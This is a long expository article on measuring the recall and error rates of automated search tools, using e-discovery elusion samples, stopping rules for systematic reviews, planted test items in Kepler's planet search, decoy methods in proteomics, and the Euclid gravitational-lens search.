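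Reviewers can use the labels from such a test only once. If they retrain the tool on the misses they find, the new version will catch those items, so they have to draw a new sample to measure what it still misses.

### The dispute over elusion samples in court

Lawyers disagree about whether an elusion sample is enough to validate a review. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, argues that it is not. Its author, Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs in several large lawsuits, and plaintiffs generally gain from stricter checks. His main argument is that an elusion sample covers only the documents that a ranked review leaves unread. Relying on the sample alone therefore assumes that reviewers made no mistakes in the documents they read and marked relevant or irrelevant.

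Forrest gives an invented example with five million documents.

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With the elusion sample alone, estimated recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the high assumed rate at which reviewers wrongly rejected documents, 40% of the irrelevant pile. If they had wrongly rejected 2%, the three samples would give a recall of 70%, close to the elusion estimate.

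Real reviews have shown large gaps too. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman and others, based on 169,000 documents from a real case, in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In one, it gave 91% where the fuller method gave 55%. ACEDS also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which the software reported 100% recall because an elusion sample contained nothing relevant. An expert then labelled a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had treated each document, and this put recall at 64%. Contract reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, and the software had then learned from their mistakes.

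The 64% depends on one expert's judgment of what was relevant. Relevant documents were scarce in that collection, so a few wrong labels could have changed the figure a lot. Still, reviewer disagreement alone seems unlikely to explain gaps this large in several reviews.

Part of the case for the elusion sample is that American courts usually let the side producing the documents choose the search method, on the ground that it knows the documents best. Courts are also wary of letting a dispute over the search grow into a second lawsuit. And if the question is only whether the software has rejected many relevant documents, an elusion sample is the right test. It also takes the least labelling, because people label only rejected documents, which are the only ones the software could have missed.

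Once a party quotes a recall figure for the whole review, though, the critics seem to be right. The opposing side will never see a relevant document if a reviewer wrongly rejected it or nobody opened it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof applies to both kinds of miss, since a sample cannot limit the misses in a pile it leaves out. In Forrest's design, the two extra samples add 1,000 documents to the 2,000 from the unread pile, which is little extra work in a case with five million. Shuffling the three samples together also prevents reviewers from knowing which documents come from the discard pile.

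Several courts have ordered the fuller check. Forrest took his sample sizes from a 2018 order in a price-fixing case about broiler chickens. The court handling sexual assault claims against Uber rejected the company's plan to use only an elusion sample and required the same three samples. In April 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New Jersey did the same in a case about insulin prices. She wrote that she was reluctant to impose one side's methods on the other, but that, on a limited record, the defendant had not shown its own plan was reasonable. This does not amount to a general rule that elusion samples are inadequate.

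Courts seem likely to treat language models in the same way. *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, discusses *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal decision in California from June 30, 2026. The firm takes the decision to mean that review by generative AI is a new form of technology-assisted review and that the same principles apply. It adds that courts still resist inquiries into how the other side searched unless there is evidence of a specific gap in what it handed over. This makes it hard for the receiving side to challenge a search, because there is rarely evidence that a document is missing.

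WilmerHale also expects courts to let parties narrow the collection with search terms before they use the AI. Documents that the search terms exclude never reach the tool, so testing the documents the tool rejected will not find them. ACEDS calculates that if the search terms catch 50% of the relevant documents and the tool catches 70% of those, the whole process has a recall of 35%.

### Rules for when to stop reading

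Many reviewers stop after a long run of irrelevant documents. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tried this on 21 collections from past reviews, with a target of finding 95% of the relevant documents. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the target 39% of the time. A longer run is safer, but nobody knows in advance how long it needs to be. In Kempny and colleagues' simulations, the longest gap between two relevant studies averaged 2% of the collection in one review and 31% in another, and the worst single gap was 61%. They also mention a real review in which the reviewers stopped after 100 irrelevant papers in a row, having read 2,908 of about 35,000. By going through reference lists, the reviewers later found more relevant papers among the unread ones.

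Another approach is to estimate the number of relevant documents from a random sample at the start, and stop after finding that many. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate the results for 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and a first sample of 1,000. In 48% of cases, the estimate is too low and people stop before reaching 95% recall. In another 29%, it is so high that they never reach the number and read everything. The rule works in the remaining 23%.

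The target method is more reliable. Reviewers read documents at random until they have found, say, ten relevant ones. They then start a ranked review from scratch, without telling the software about the ten, and stop when it has brought up all ten. If the review had found only 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that it had found all ten would be under 3%. The ten serve the same purpose as planted test items, but they come from the collection itself. When relevant documents are rare, finding the ten is the most laborious part, and in the ten-million-item collection it would take about 10,000 readings.

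Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's own rule gives a statistical guarantee. At some point reviewers leave the ranking and read the remaining documents in random order. After each one, they work out the smallest number of relevant documents that could have been left at the switch if recall were still below the target. Then they calculate the probability of finding as few as they have found:

p = P(X ≤ k), with X ~ Hypergeometric(N, K, n)

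Here N is the number of documents unread at the switch, K is that smallest number of relevant ones, n is the number of documents people have read since, and k is how many of those were relevant. People can stop reading when p falls below 5%.

The amount of extra reading depends on how many relevant documents there are. In one test collection of 5,999 computer science papers, 47 were relevant. Reviewers who have found 45 of them have reached 95% recall, but to confirm this they must rule out three or more relevant papers among the 5,029 still unread, because 45 out of 48 would be less than 95%. That means reading nearly 3,200 more papers, even if none of them is relevant. In a medical collection with 240 relevant papers, reviewers only have to rule out 13 or more among 3,369 unread papers, which means reading about 690.

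In the tests, this rule missed the 95% target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading. A variant that treats the latest stretch of ranked documents as if it were a random sample missed the target in about 1% of runs and saved 17%. It assumes that the documents the software puts forward are at least as likely to be relevant as the ones it leaves behind. If the software fails to recognize some kinds of relevant document, that may be false for those documents. Both versions also test again after every document, which makes the search more likely to end early by chance. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not formally correct for this, though the results suggest that it did little harm.

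A saving of 15% or 17% is small next to what vendors and early studies have promised, but the promised savings usually depend on people knowing when they have found everything. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a stopping rule for systematic reviews should let users set the target recall, state how confident they can be of having reached it, and require no settings that depend on results they don't yet have. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents meets none of these requirements. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on what rule to use instead.

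### Stopping once the conclusion is settled

When a search serves a single decision, people may be able to make that decision long before they have found everything. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested this on 135 questions from reviews of diagnostic tests. One question was whether a medical test detects more than 75% of the people who have the disease. Reviewers update the combined estimate each time they find a relevant study, and stop when its 95% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of 75%. By then they had, on average, found only 42% of the relevant studies and read about a quarter of the collection. Their answer matched the one from all the evidence 92.6% of the time. For a similar question about false alarms, they had found 31% of the relevant studies, and their answer matched 97% of the time.

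About one in fourteen answers to the question about detection therefore differed from what the full evidence would have given. This may be partly because reviewers look at the interval again after every study, so it gives less than 95% protection over the whole search. The target method, with five hidden documents, gave the same answer as the full evidence 99.7% of the time, but people had to read two thirds of the collection.

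A second paper puts a price on the trade-off. In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), Fletcher and Stevenson have people read on only while

(chance that the next document matters) × (value of knowing the truth) > cost of reading it

They tested the rule on patent applications, where a single earlier document describing the invention is enough to reject the application. When both kinds of mistake were treated as equally bad, one version of the rule stopped after 3.3 documents on average and led to the right decision 92.4% of the time. A rule with a statistical recall guarantee took 2,148 documents and was always right.

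The short search did far better on Fletcher and Stevenson's measure, but they assumed that a wrong decision costs only as much as reading 500 documents. From their figures, the long search is better if a wrong decision costs more than reading about 28,000 documents, or roughly £140,000 at their illustrative price of £5 a document. A patent dispute can easily cost more than that. There are also sensible choices between these extremes, such as reading a fixed 100 documents, which led to the right decision 95.8% of the time.

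These rules make sense only when someone knows beforehand what the search is for. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019) recommends that reviewers stop only when they have enough for every purpose of the review, including any subgroups they want to report on. A party with a legal duty to hand over documents can't stop searching just because it has made up its own mind about the case.

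### Estimating the total from overlapping searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works for two searches of one collection. Suppose one search finds 800 positives and another finds 700, with 560 in common. The second search found 560 of the first one's 800, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the positives, there must be 700 / 0.7 = 1,000 of them:

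estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Together, the searches found 940 different positives, so about 60 are missing. Nobody had to read a sample of the unflagged items to estimate this.

The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the second search is as likely to find one of the 800 as any other positive. Suppose there are another 250 positives in scanned pages that neither search can read. The counts are still 800, 700 and 560, and the estimate is still 1,000, but the true total is 1,250. Recall appears to be 94% but is really 75%. In less extreme cases the estimate also tends to be too low, because both searches tend to find the easy items and miss the hard ones. The estimate can be too high if the searches specialise. If one covers mostly emails and the other mostly attachments, they will have few finds in common however thorough they are.

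The statistician Anne Chao developed an estimator for the number of positives that a large set of searches has missed. The estimate is about f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of positives that exactly one search found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If twenty searches find 900 positives, 120 of them once and 90 twice, then by this estimate they missed about 80. If many positives were found only once, there are probably many others that every search narrowly missed. When some positives are harder to find than others, the estimate is better read as a minimum.

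Bron and colleagues build Chao's estimator into a ranked review that uses several classifiers. Reviewers stop when the estimate suggests that few relevant documents remain. They report that this method performed well in simulations on several collections. However, the classifiers all learn from the same reviewers' decisions, so they could easily all miss a kind of document that no reviewer has come across. Capture-recapture is therefore more convincing as evidence that a search has missed a lot than as evidence that it has missed very little.

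### Language models that judge every record

Language models are now cheap enough to judge every abstract, so there is no need to rank them and choose a stopping point. In *Every Record or Rank and Stop?*, a November 2026 conference abstract from the firm Cogience, Malik and Goodlad report a trial with Claude Opus 4.8. They told the model what the review was meant to find and set it up to include uncertain records. People had also judged all 1,268 records in four Cochrane reviews, and the model kept all 100 abstracts that they had kept. On a larger set of 38 topics, it kept 191 of 202 relevant records, a recall of 94.6%.

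The two models that Madeyski and colleagues compared did much worse, finding fewer than half of the relevant papers or none. Those models were older and had different instructions, so a recall figure for language models in general means little. The new figures also have wide margins of error. Finding 100 out of 100 is consistent with a true recall of about 96%, and finding 191 out of 202 with anything from roughly 90% to 97%. The abstract doesn't give the number of false alarms, which determines how much work is left for people.

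Malik and Goodlad's method still needs an elusion test, with the same sample sizes as before. They argue that it avoids the main danger of ranked review, which is that nobody sees the studies missed in the unread tail. The model does log a reason for each exclusion, which people can look up, but no person has read the excluded records, so a wrong exclusion is just as hidden as in a ranked review. Most of the 11 misses occurred because the deciding term was absent from the abstract, so a second run of the same model would probably miss the same studies.

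Cochrane, which publishes many of the best-known systematic reviews in medicine, has been cautious about leaving records unread. Callaghan and colleagues report that its handbook has described ranked screening since version 6.0 and, since version 6.3, has cited research suggesting that the stopping problem can be overcome. But version 6.4, the current one when they wrote in November 2024, did not recommend stopping early or explain how to tell a good stopping rule from a bad one.

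*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) covers 96 reviews in which software excluded records without a person reading them. Of these, 57 did not report their stopping rule, including about 70% of the Cochrane reviews. Only seven discussed how the automatic exclusions might have limited or biased the results.

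## Can planted test items stand in for checking?

An elusion test takes a lot of reading when positives are rare. Testers can avoid this by making positives and hiding them in the collection. Suppose they plant 1,000 in the invented collection of ten million items, and the tool flags 900. Its recall on planted items is 90%, give or take about two percentage points, and nobody has had to read any unflagged items. An elusion test of the same tool needed about 63,000 readings for a good chance of showing that recall was at least 80%.

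Testers can also plant decoys, items that cannot be right answers. If the tool reports some of them, it has probably reported other wrong items too, and the number of reported decoys helps to estimate how many. Both methods assume that the tool treats planted items as it treats real ones of the same kind. Astronomers who look for planets and chemists who identify proteins have studied this assumption extensively.

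### Planted planets

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars between 2009 and 2013. When a planet's orbit takes it in front of its star, the star dims slightly once per orbit. Software called the Kepler pipeline searches each star's brightness record (its light curve) for dips that repeat at regular intervals. A second program, the Robovetter, tests each detection to determine whether it counts as a planet candidate. The Robovetter mostly compares measurements with thresholds, so it is simpler than a modern classifier, but its output is just as hard to check.

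*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes the final catalogue, for which the Robovetter accepted 4,034 of about 32,500 detections. Astronomers cannot confirm most of these candidates directly because the stars are too dim and the planets too small.

*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the pipeline's recall. The researchers added one simulated planet to the data for each of 146,295 stars and ran the pipeline as usual. It detected 45,281 of the planets, or 31%, but the researchers had deliberately made many of the signals too weak to detect, to see where detection starts to fail. The pipeline found 90% to 95% of the strong signals. It did best on stars with steady light (about 97%) and worse on stars whose own brightness varies (90%) or that are very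 faint (81%).

Planting more strong signals would have raised the overall recall of 31%, so that figure is a poor guide to the share of real planets the search finds. Recall for each kind of signal is more useful. Astronomers can count the real candidates within a narrow range of orbital period and signal strength, then correct that count using the recall for that range.

The Robovetter then accepted 85.2% of the planted planets that the pipeline had detected. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars, it accepted 76.7%. A test on known planets would have given a much better result, since the Robovetter accepted about 98% of the 2,279 confirmed planets in the catalogue. Confirmed planets tend to have clear signals because those are easier to confirm, while the planted ones included many weak signals with long periods.

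The stage at which testers plant the items also matters. Christiansen and colleagues added their planets to the image pixels, before the software had produced any light curves, so the test covered nearly every step at which a planet could get lost. This took so much computing that they could plant only one planet per star. In separate experiments, the Kepler team planted about 600,000 signals in the finished light curves of each of roughly 100 stars. These experiments showed how much individual stars differ, but not what the earlier steps lose.

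People judged the detections in earlier catalogues by eye. Christiansen and colleagues call removing people from the process the most important step towards measuring the pipeline's recall. A program can judge tens of thousands of planted signals exactly as it judged the real ones, which a panel of astronomers could hardly do. But the results hold only for the version tested, and recall varied significantly between versions of the pipeline. Anyone who updates a classifier or moves to a new language model should run the planted items again, which takes little human work because the answers are already known.

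Planted items reveal only the kinds of misses that testers thought to test for. Some planets, for example, orbit two stars, and their transits come at irregular intervals. The pipeline looks for transits at regular intervals, and the catalogue includes none of the known planets of this type. The planted planets all had regular orbits, so the measured recall doesn't reflect these misses.

The same mistake can happen with text collections. A lawyer who writes test emails for a price-fixing case will probably make them mention prices, while some of the real conspirators will have been more careful. Suppose that 80% of the positives in the invented collection are plainly worded and the other 20% are guarded, and that the tool finds 98% of the plain ones but only 58% of the guarded ones. Its recall is then 90%, which means it finds 9,000 of the 10,000 positives. If all the planted emails are plainly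 worded, the lawyers will estimate recall at 98% and think the tool has missed about 180 documents, when it has missed 1,000.

### Planted false alarms

Thompson and colleagues also wanted to know what share of the candidates was not just noise, which they call reliability. It is close to precision, except that it leaves out other mistakes, such as taking a pair of eclipsing stars for a planet. To measure it, they needed light curves with realistic noise and no planets, which they made from the real data in two ways. Inversion turns a light curve upside down, so the dips from real planets become bumps and any dip the pipeline finds is a false alarm. Scrambling reorders the years of data, so real transits no longer repeat regularly but the noise within each year stays the same.

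Together, these gave 28,735 false alarms, of which the Robovetter accepted only 119. It rejected the other 99.6%, a share that Thompson and colleagues call its effectiveness, E. They then estimated the reliability of the real catalogue:

reliability = 1 − (detections rejected / detections accepted) × (1 − E) / E

The Robovetter rejected about 28,500 detections in the real data. If those were 99.6% of all the false alarms, roughly 120 more got through, which is 3% of the 4,034 candidates. The catalogue as a whole was therefore about 97% reliable.

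For weak signals with periods longer than 200 days, reliability was only about 37%, even though the Robovetter rejected 98.8% of the planted false alarms. This is the base-rate effect again, because real planets are very scarce among these detections. These signals also include those from the planets most like Earth, which many people care about most.

The 37% depends heavily on the choice of decoys. Reliability was 24% with inverted data alone and 51% with scrambled data alone, although effectiveness was similar, at 98.5% and 99.1%. Inversion is good at reproducing a kind of electronic noise that tends to repeat every 372 days, the time the telescope takes to orbit the Sun. Scrambling is better at reproducing unrelated dips that happen to line up. Thompson and colleagues think the true reliability probably lies between the two results. When they recalculated it many times with random halves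 of the combined decoys, the results had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The gap between 24% and 51% is a better guide to the uncertainty, since the random halves all contain roughly the same mixture of the two kinds of decoy.

Thompson and colleagues tried to make the decoys resemble real false alarms. They left out stars with known planets, because a planet's signal turned upside down looks like nothing in the real data. The Robovetter rejects such signals easily, so including them would have made the catalogue seem more reliable than it was. They also compared why the Robovetter rejected decoys with why it rejected real detections. The proportions failing each test were broadly similar, but differed by up to 40% for some orbital periods.

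Correcting for false alarms more than halved one of Kepler's main estimates, the number of planets per star with a size and orbital period within 20% of Earth's. Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates*, found that the correction lowered the estimate from 0.034 to 0.015 for stars like the Sun or somewhat cooler, though both figures have wide margins of error.

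*Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates*, a later paper by Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2020), offers some evidence that such corrections work. It compared four catalogues made with Robovetter thresholds of varying strictness. The planet rates from the four catalogues agreed only after they were corrected for false alarms. That agreement would be surprising if the decoys had been badly unrepresentative. But a type of false alarm that resembles none of the decoys and passes at every threshold would inflate all four rates alike. The Kepler team had also used the same decoys to tune the thresholds, which tends to make a tool look better than it is. Fresh decoys would give a fairer test, and the team later produced two more scrambled versions of the data.

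### Target-decoy competition

Chemists who study proteins routinely use decoys. They cut the proteins in a sample into short pieces called peptides, and a mass spectrometer breaks up the peptides and weighs the fragments. This produces a spectrum for each peptide, or sometimes one for several peptides at once. Software then compares the spectra with a database of peptides that might be in the sample and reports the best matches. Laboratories have far too many matches to check by hand, so they try to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong items among those reported, usually aiming for 1%.

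The standard method is target-decoy competition. For a list of peptides, one version works like this:

1. For each real peptide in the database (a target), the software makes a decoy by shuffling or reversing the order of its amino acids.
2. It compares every spectrum with targets and decoys together and keeps only the best match.
3. It gives each peptide the score of its best match, and from each pair of target and decoy it keeps the one that scored higher.
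4. It sorts the winners by score. At each possible cutoff, it counts the targets (T) and decoys (D) above the line and calculates (D + 1) / T.
5. It picks the lowest cutoff at which this ratio is no more than 1%, reports the targets above it and discards the decoys.

With 5,000 targets and 49 decoys above the line, the ratio is (49 + 1) / 5,000, or 1%. Adding one to the decoy count makes the estimate slightly cautious, which matters most for short lists. Even with no decoys above the line, the software needs at least 100 targets there before it can report anything at 1%.

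The method relies on the equal-chance assumption that a wrong winner is at least as likely to be a decoy as a target, whatever its score. If that holds, the 49 decoys suggest that there are no more than about 49 wrong targets. If wrong winners were twice as likely to be targets as decoys, there would be about 98 wrong targets, and the software would still report a 1% error rate when the true rate was 2%.

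Madej and Lam (2025), in *Query Mix-Max Method for FDR Estimation Supported by Entrapment Queries*, point out that whether the assumption holds depends strongly on how people make the decoys. If a spectrum comes from a peptide that is missing from the database, a close relative in the database can get a high score by mistake, while a shuffled decoy probably won't. Many programs also use the decoy labels to train a classifier that re-ranks the matches. If the classifier learns to recognise decoys instead of wrong matches, it moves the decoys down the list and leaves wrong target matches near the top.

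### Decoys that the tool doesn't know about

The software needs labels on the decoys to count them. To test whether its error rates are right, people can use a method called entrapment, in which they add a second set of false sequences without labeling them as false. These may come from a species that is not in the sample, or they may be shuffled versions of the real sequences. Without the labels, the software treats them as ordinary targets, and the testers then count how many it reported.

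Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, worked out what these counts can show. They write N_E for the number of entrapment sequences that the software reports, N_T for the number of original targets it reports, and r for the size of the entrapment database divided by the size of the original one. The combined estimate of the share of wrong results is

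N_E × (1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E)

and the lower bound is

N_E / (N_T + N_E)

Suppose the software reports 990 original targets and 10 entrapment sequences, and the two databases are the same size, so r is 1. The lower bound counts only the 10 entrapment sequences as wrong, which gives 10 of 1,000, or 1%. But wrong matches should fall on original targets about as often as on entrapment sequences, so the combined estimate adds another 10 and gives 2%.

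The combined estimate tends to be too high because some of the original peptides really are in the sample, so reporting them is correct. The software's claim about its error rate is probably sound if the claimed rate is above this estimate, and probably false if it is below the lower bound. In the example, a claimed rate of 1% falls between the two, so the test is inconclusive.

For shuffled sequences, Wen and colleagues developed a tighter upper estimate, the paired method, which compares each entrapment sequence with the real sequence it came from. The combined estimate with r = 1 counts every reported entrapment sequence as two errors. The paired method counts it as one error if the real sequence scored higher, two if the real sequence fell below the cutoff, and three if the real sequence scored lower but was still reported. If three of the 10 entrapment sequences fall into the first case,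 six into the second and one into the third, they count as 18 errors, and the estimate is 18 / 1,000, or 1.8%.

Many researchers had used the lower bound as if it could show that a tool was accurate. Others had used N_E / (r × N_T), which is usually too low and occasionally too high. Of 17 earlier validations that Wen and colleagues list, only three were sound evidence that a tool kept to its claimed error rate. A lower bound can still expose a failure when it exceeds the claimed rate. Feng, Li and colleagues (*Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps*, 2017) used one to test several search programs at a claimed protein error rate of 1%. On one dataset, the lower bound was 3.2% for one program and 2.7% for another.

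Wen and colleagues then tested three popular tools for data-independent acquisition, a technique in which the spectrometer breaks up many peptides at once, so their fragments overlap in the spectra. They used ten datasets, though only four were suitable for one of the tools, EncyclopeDIA. These are the lower bounds and paired estimates for two of the datasets, with each tool set to a 1% error rate.

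| Tool | Human sample, peptides | Human sample, proteins | Single cell, peptides | Single cell, proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 0.9–1.7% | 2.1–2.6% | 2.3–4.7% | 2.0–3.5% |
| Spectronaut | 0.7–1.3% | 2.0–3.0% | 3.8–7.6% | 3.0–5.6% |
| EncyclopeDIA | 0.7–1.2% | 6.7–9.1% | not tested | not tested |

None of the three consistently kept to its claimed error rate. The results for peptides were mostly inconclusive, but the error rates for proteins were usually too high, and the single-cell data gave some of the worst results. On that dataset, DIA-NN reported about 48% more peptides than it would have at an estimated error rate of 1%. Laboratories often compare tools by how many proteins each one finds at a claimed error rate of 1%, so a tool that understates its errors can look more sensitive than its competitors.

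One objection is that testing tools with shuffled sequences is circular when the tools themselves rely on shuffled decoys. If shuffled sequences are easier to reject than real wrong answers, both the test and the tools will understate the errors. Wen and colleagues accept that the objection has some merit, but the lower bound requires only that the entrapment sequences are absent from the sample. The failures they found therefore stand, though a pass is weaker evidence. Results with sequences from a plant, *Arabidopsis*, were similar for several older tools, but a species used this way may be too closely or too distantly related to the one in the sample, or may have contaminated the sample.

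### When the tool treats planted items differently

In a search with several stages, an early stage can remove planted items without anyone noticing. Researchers who study gut bacteria, for example, may have to search a database of nearly ten million protein sequences. To make this manageable, they search once, keep only the proteins with enough evidence, and search the shorter list again. Proteins that are really in the sample tend to survive the first stage, whereas planted ones survive only by luck.

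Suppose the database starts with equal numbers of real and planted proteins, and the first stage keeps 2,000 real and 250 planted ones. Wrong matches in the second search are then about eight times as likely to land on a real protein as on a planted one. If the search reports 10 planted proteins, that suggests it also reported about 80 real proteins by mistake, but an analyst who still assumes equal numbers will estimate 10.

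In *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, Yi and Fu (2026) tie each planted sequence to a real one, so that the first stage of a staged search keeps or discards both together. They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with known answers. Ordinary entrapment suggested that the staged searches kept to their claimed error rates even when they did not, while fused entrapment's estimates closely matched the true rates.

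On two real sets of gut samples, the new test showed that the usual staged search exceeded its stated error rate of 1%. The search had the same flaw as the old test, because its first stage discarded decoys too readily. When Yi and Fu tied the decoys to their targets in the search too, the error rate stayed close to 1%. The corrected staged search still found 26% more peptides than a single search in one dataset and 52% more in the other.

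Any filter can cause this problem if planted items are more or less likely to pass it than the real items they stand for. A company might remove duplicate emails, or emails with no known sender, before its classifier sees them. If the planted emails have no known sender, none will reach the classifier, and its recall will appear to be zero. People would notice that quickly, but they might well overlook a filter that removed a fifth of the planted emails.

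Testers can look for such differences before they rely on the results by training a separate classifier to tell planted items from real ones of the same kind. If the classifier succeeds, the tool under test may be able to tell them apart too. A failure is mildly reassuring, though the tool may respond to something the classifier missed. A stricter check uses a sample whose contents are known. Wen and colleagues took spectra from a mixture of 18 known proteins and searched them against a database that also held a far larger number of castor bean peptides, so any match to a castor bean peptide had to be wrong. The combined and paired estimates agreed closely with a direct count of the errors.

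Another option is to plant real items from somewhere else. Madej and Lam add spectra from another organism to the ones being searched, so nobody has to invent decoys. In their simulations, the estimated error rates were accurate when there were about as many planted spectra as sample spectra. With half as many planted spectra, the estimates were mostly too high, but slightly too low for error rates below 1%. Accuracy also depends on how closely the two organisms are related.

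People can compare planted positives with real ones they have already found. If the tool gives the planted ones much higher scores, they are too easy. But people usually know about those real positives because a tool flagged them, so they are likely to be easier than the ones it missed. Positives from an elusion test would make a better comparison, but such a test often finds none when positives are rare.

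## What happened when AI searched 68 million galaxy images?

Astronomers looking for gravitational lenses in images from the Euclid space telescope used random samples, planted items and known positives in a single search, and published enough of their counts for outsiders to follow the calculations. In a strong lens, one galaxy bends the light of another behind it into arcs, rings or several images. Fewer than one in a thousand observed galaxies are strong lenses, because the two galaxies must line up almost exactly as seen from Earth.

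### The trial in 2025

The trial covered 63 square degrees of sky and about 1.09 million images. Five teams supplied eight neural networks, which scored every image. Volunteers on the Space Warps website then looked at 115,000 of them: 80,000 that the networks scored highly and 40,000 drawn at random, with some overlap. Experts graded about 7,700 images, mostly the top 1,000 from each of five networks and about 2,700 that the volunteers favoured. They judged 250 as definite lenses (grade A) and 247 as probable lenses (grade B).

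In their paper on the trial, Holloway and colleagues combined the networks and the volunteers into one classifier. Because a score of 0.9 from one network can mean something different from 0.9 from another, they first used half the images to measure what share of those with a given score were lenses. They then combined these calibrated scores as if each were independent evidence, and tested the result on the other half. With the cutoff set to catch half the lenses, 52% of the images it selected were lenses, compared with 0.05% for images picked at random.

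Much of this came from the volunteers. At the same recall, the best single network had a precision of 7.3%, the second best 2.1% and the worst 0.07%, barely better than chance. Without the volunteers, the best combination of networks caught only 25% of the lenses at 50% precision, about half as many as with their help. On the random images, the volunteers alone reached 68% precision at 50% recall, but that sample held few lenses, and they could never have looked at all one million images.

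Holloway and colleagues measured recall as a share of the lenses that the search had found, so the figure may overstate the share of all lenses that the combined classifier would catch. Experts had looked almost entirely at images that a network or the volunteers ranked highly, and another analysis from the trial suggested that the search had found about 65% of the lenses. If the combined classifier ranked all the others below the cutoff, its true recall was only about a third. Holloway and colleagues describe their results as conservative, which is right for precision because they counted every image that no expert had inspected as a non-lens, and some of those supposed false alarms must be real lenses.

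### The search in 2026

The next release of Euclid data covered 2,000 square degrees and contained about 900 million detected objects. Simple filters for brightness and compactness, meant to remove stars and very faint galaxies, left 68 million.

The team began with a quick search of 200 square degrees, in which experts found 701 definite and 544 probable lenses. These became training examples for improved networks. Training networks on lenses that earlier versions had found could make them better only at finding the kinds they already recognised. To limit this, the team also trained most of the networks on simulated lenses, and had volunteers inspect random images for kinds that the networks missed.

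The team then tested five retrained networks on another 50 square degrees. For each network, volunteers saw all of the 2,000 top-ranked images, half of the next 4,000 and a quarter of the next 8,000. They also saw about 30,000 random images. Experts then graded the roughly 3,100 images that the volunteers scored highest. From these grades, the team measured how quickly precision fell down each network's ranking, so they could set cutoffs by precision instead of raw score. In the main search, images ranked above the point where precision fell to 80% went straight to the experts, and those between the 80% and 8% points went to the volunteers.

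In a first round, the volunteers said whether each image showed a lens. Their votes counted according to how well they had done on test images with known answers:

skill = (1 + correct answers) / (2 + test images seen)

Each volunteer had one such number for lenses and another for non-lenses. Newcomers started at 0.5, which gave their votes no effect. Someone who had classified 17 of 18 images correctly in each group had a skill of 0.9 for both, and a "lens" vote from that person multiplied the odds that an image showed a lens by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Every image started with odds of about 1 to 2,000. Two such votes raised it above the 1% probability needed for a second round, in which volunteers gave grades like the experts'. Thirteen in a row would send it directly to the experts, which required a calculated chance of a mistake below one in 750 million.

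If the results were literal probabilities, there should have been no false alarms above that last threshold. In earlier searches, only 50% to 85% of such images had turned out to be definite or probable lenses. Holloway and colleagues treat the results as scores rather than probabilities, both for this reason and because the volunteers had practised on simulated lenses. The formula also multiplies votes together as if people made mistakes independently, but a spiral galaxy with a lens-like arm will probably fool many of them.

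Altogether the volunteers saw about 300,000 objects and the experts over 30,000. The catalogue lists 15,072 candidates, of which 6,073 are definite and 8,999 probable.

### How the team measured recall

One way to estimate how many lenses the search missed is to count the lenses in a random sample of the 68 million images. The team showed volunteers 50,000 random images, regardless of the networks' scores, and these yielded five definite and 16 probable lenses. Five in 50,000 suggests about 6,800 definite lenses in the whole collection, but because the count is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,200 to 15,900.

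Holloway and colleagues got a better estimate by counting the lenses the search had found and using random samples only for the ones it had lost:

recall = found / (found + lost by the networks + lost in the first volunteer round + lost in the second)

The networks' losses were measured with the 50,000 random images. To measure the volunteers' losses, experts graded about 1,000 random images from the first round and 2,000 from the second, regardless of how the volunteers had judged them. The loss at each stage is the number of lenses among the sample's rejected images, scaled up to all the images rejected at that stage. The table covers the main search area and excludes the 250 square degrees searched earlier. The ranges are plus or minus two standard deviations.

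| Stage | Definite, found | Definite, lost | Definite and probable, found | Definite and probable, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 4,000 | 490 (0–5,790) | 6,300 | 5,300 (400–21,700) |
| First volunteer round | 470 | 270 (30–1,770) | 1,600 | 7,100 (3,900–11,700) |
| Second volunteer round | 510 | 860 (630–1,190) | 2,700 | 7,000 (6,350–7,780) |

Recall was 73% for definite lenses and 34% for definite and probable lenses together. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* gives figures of 81% and 43% for the full 2,000 square degrees.

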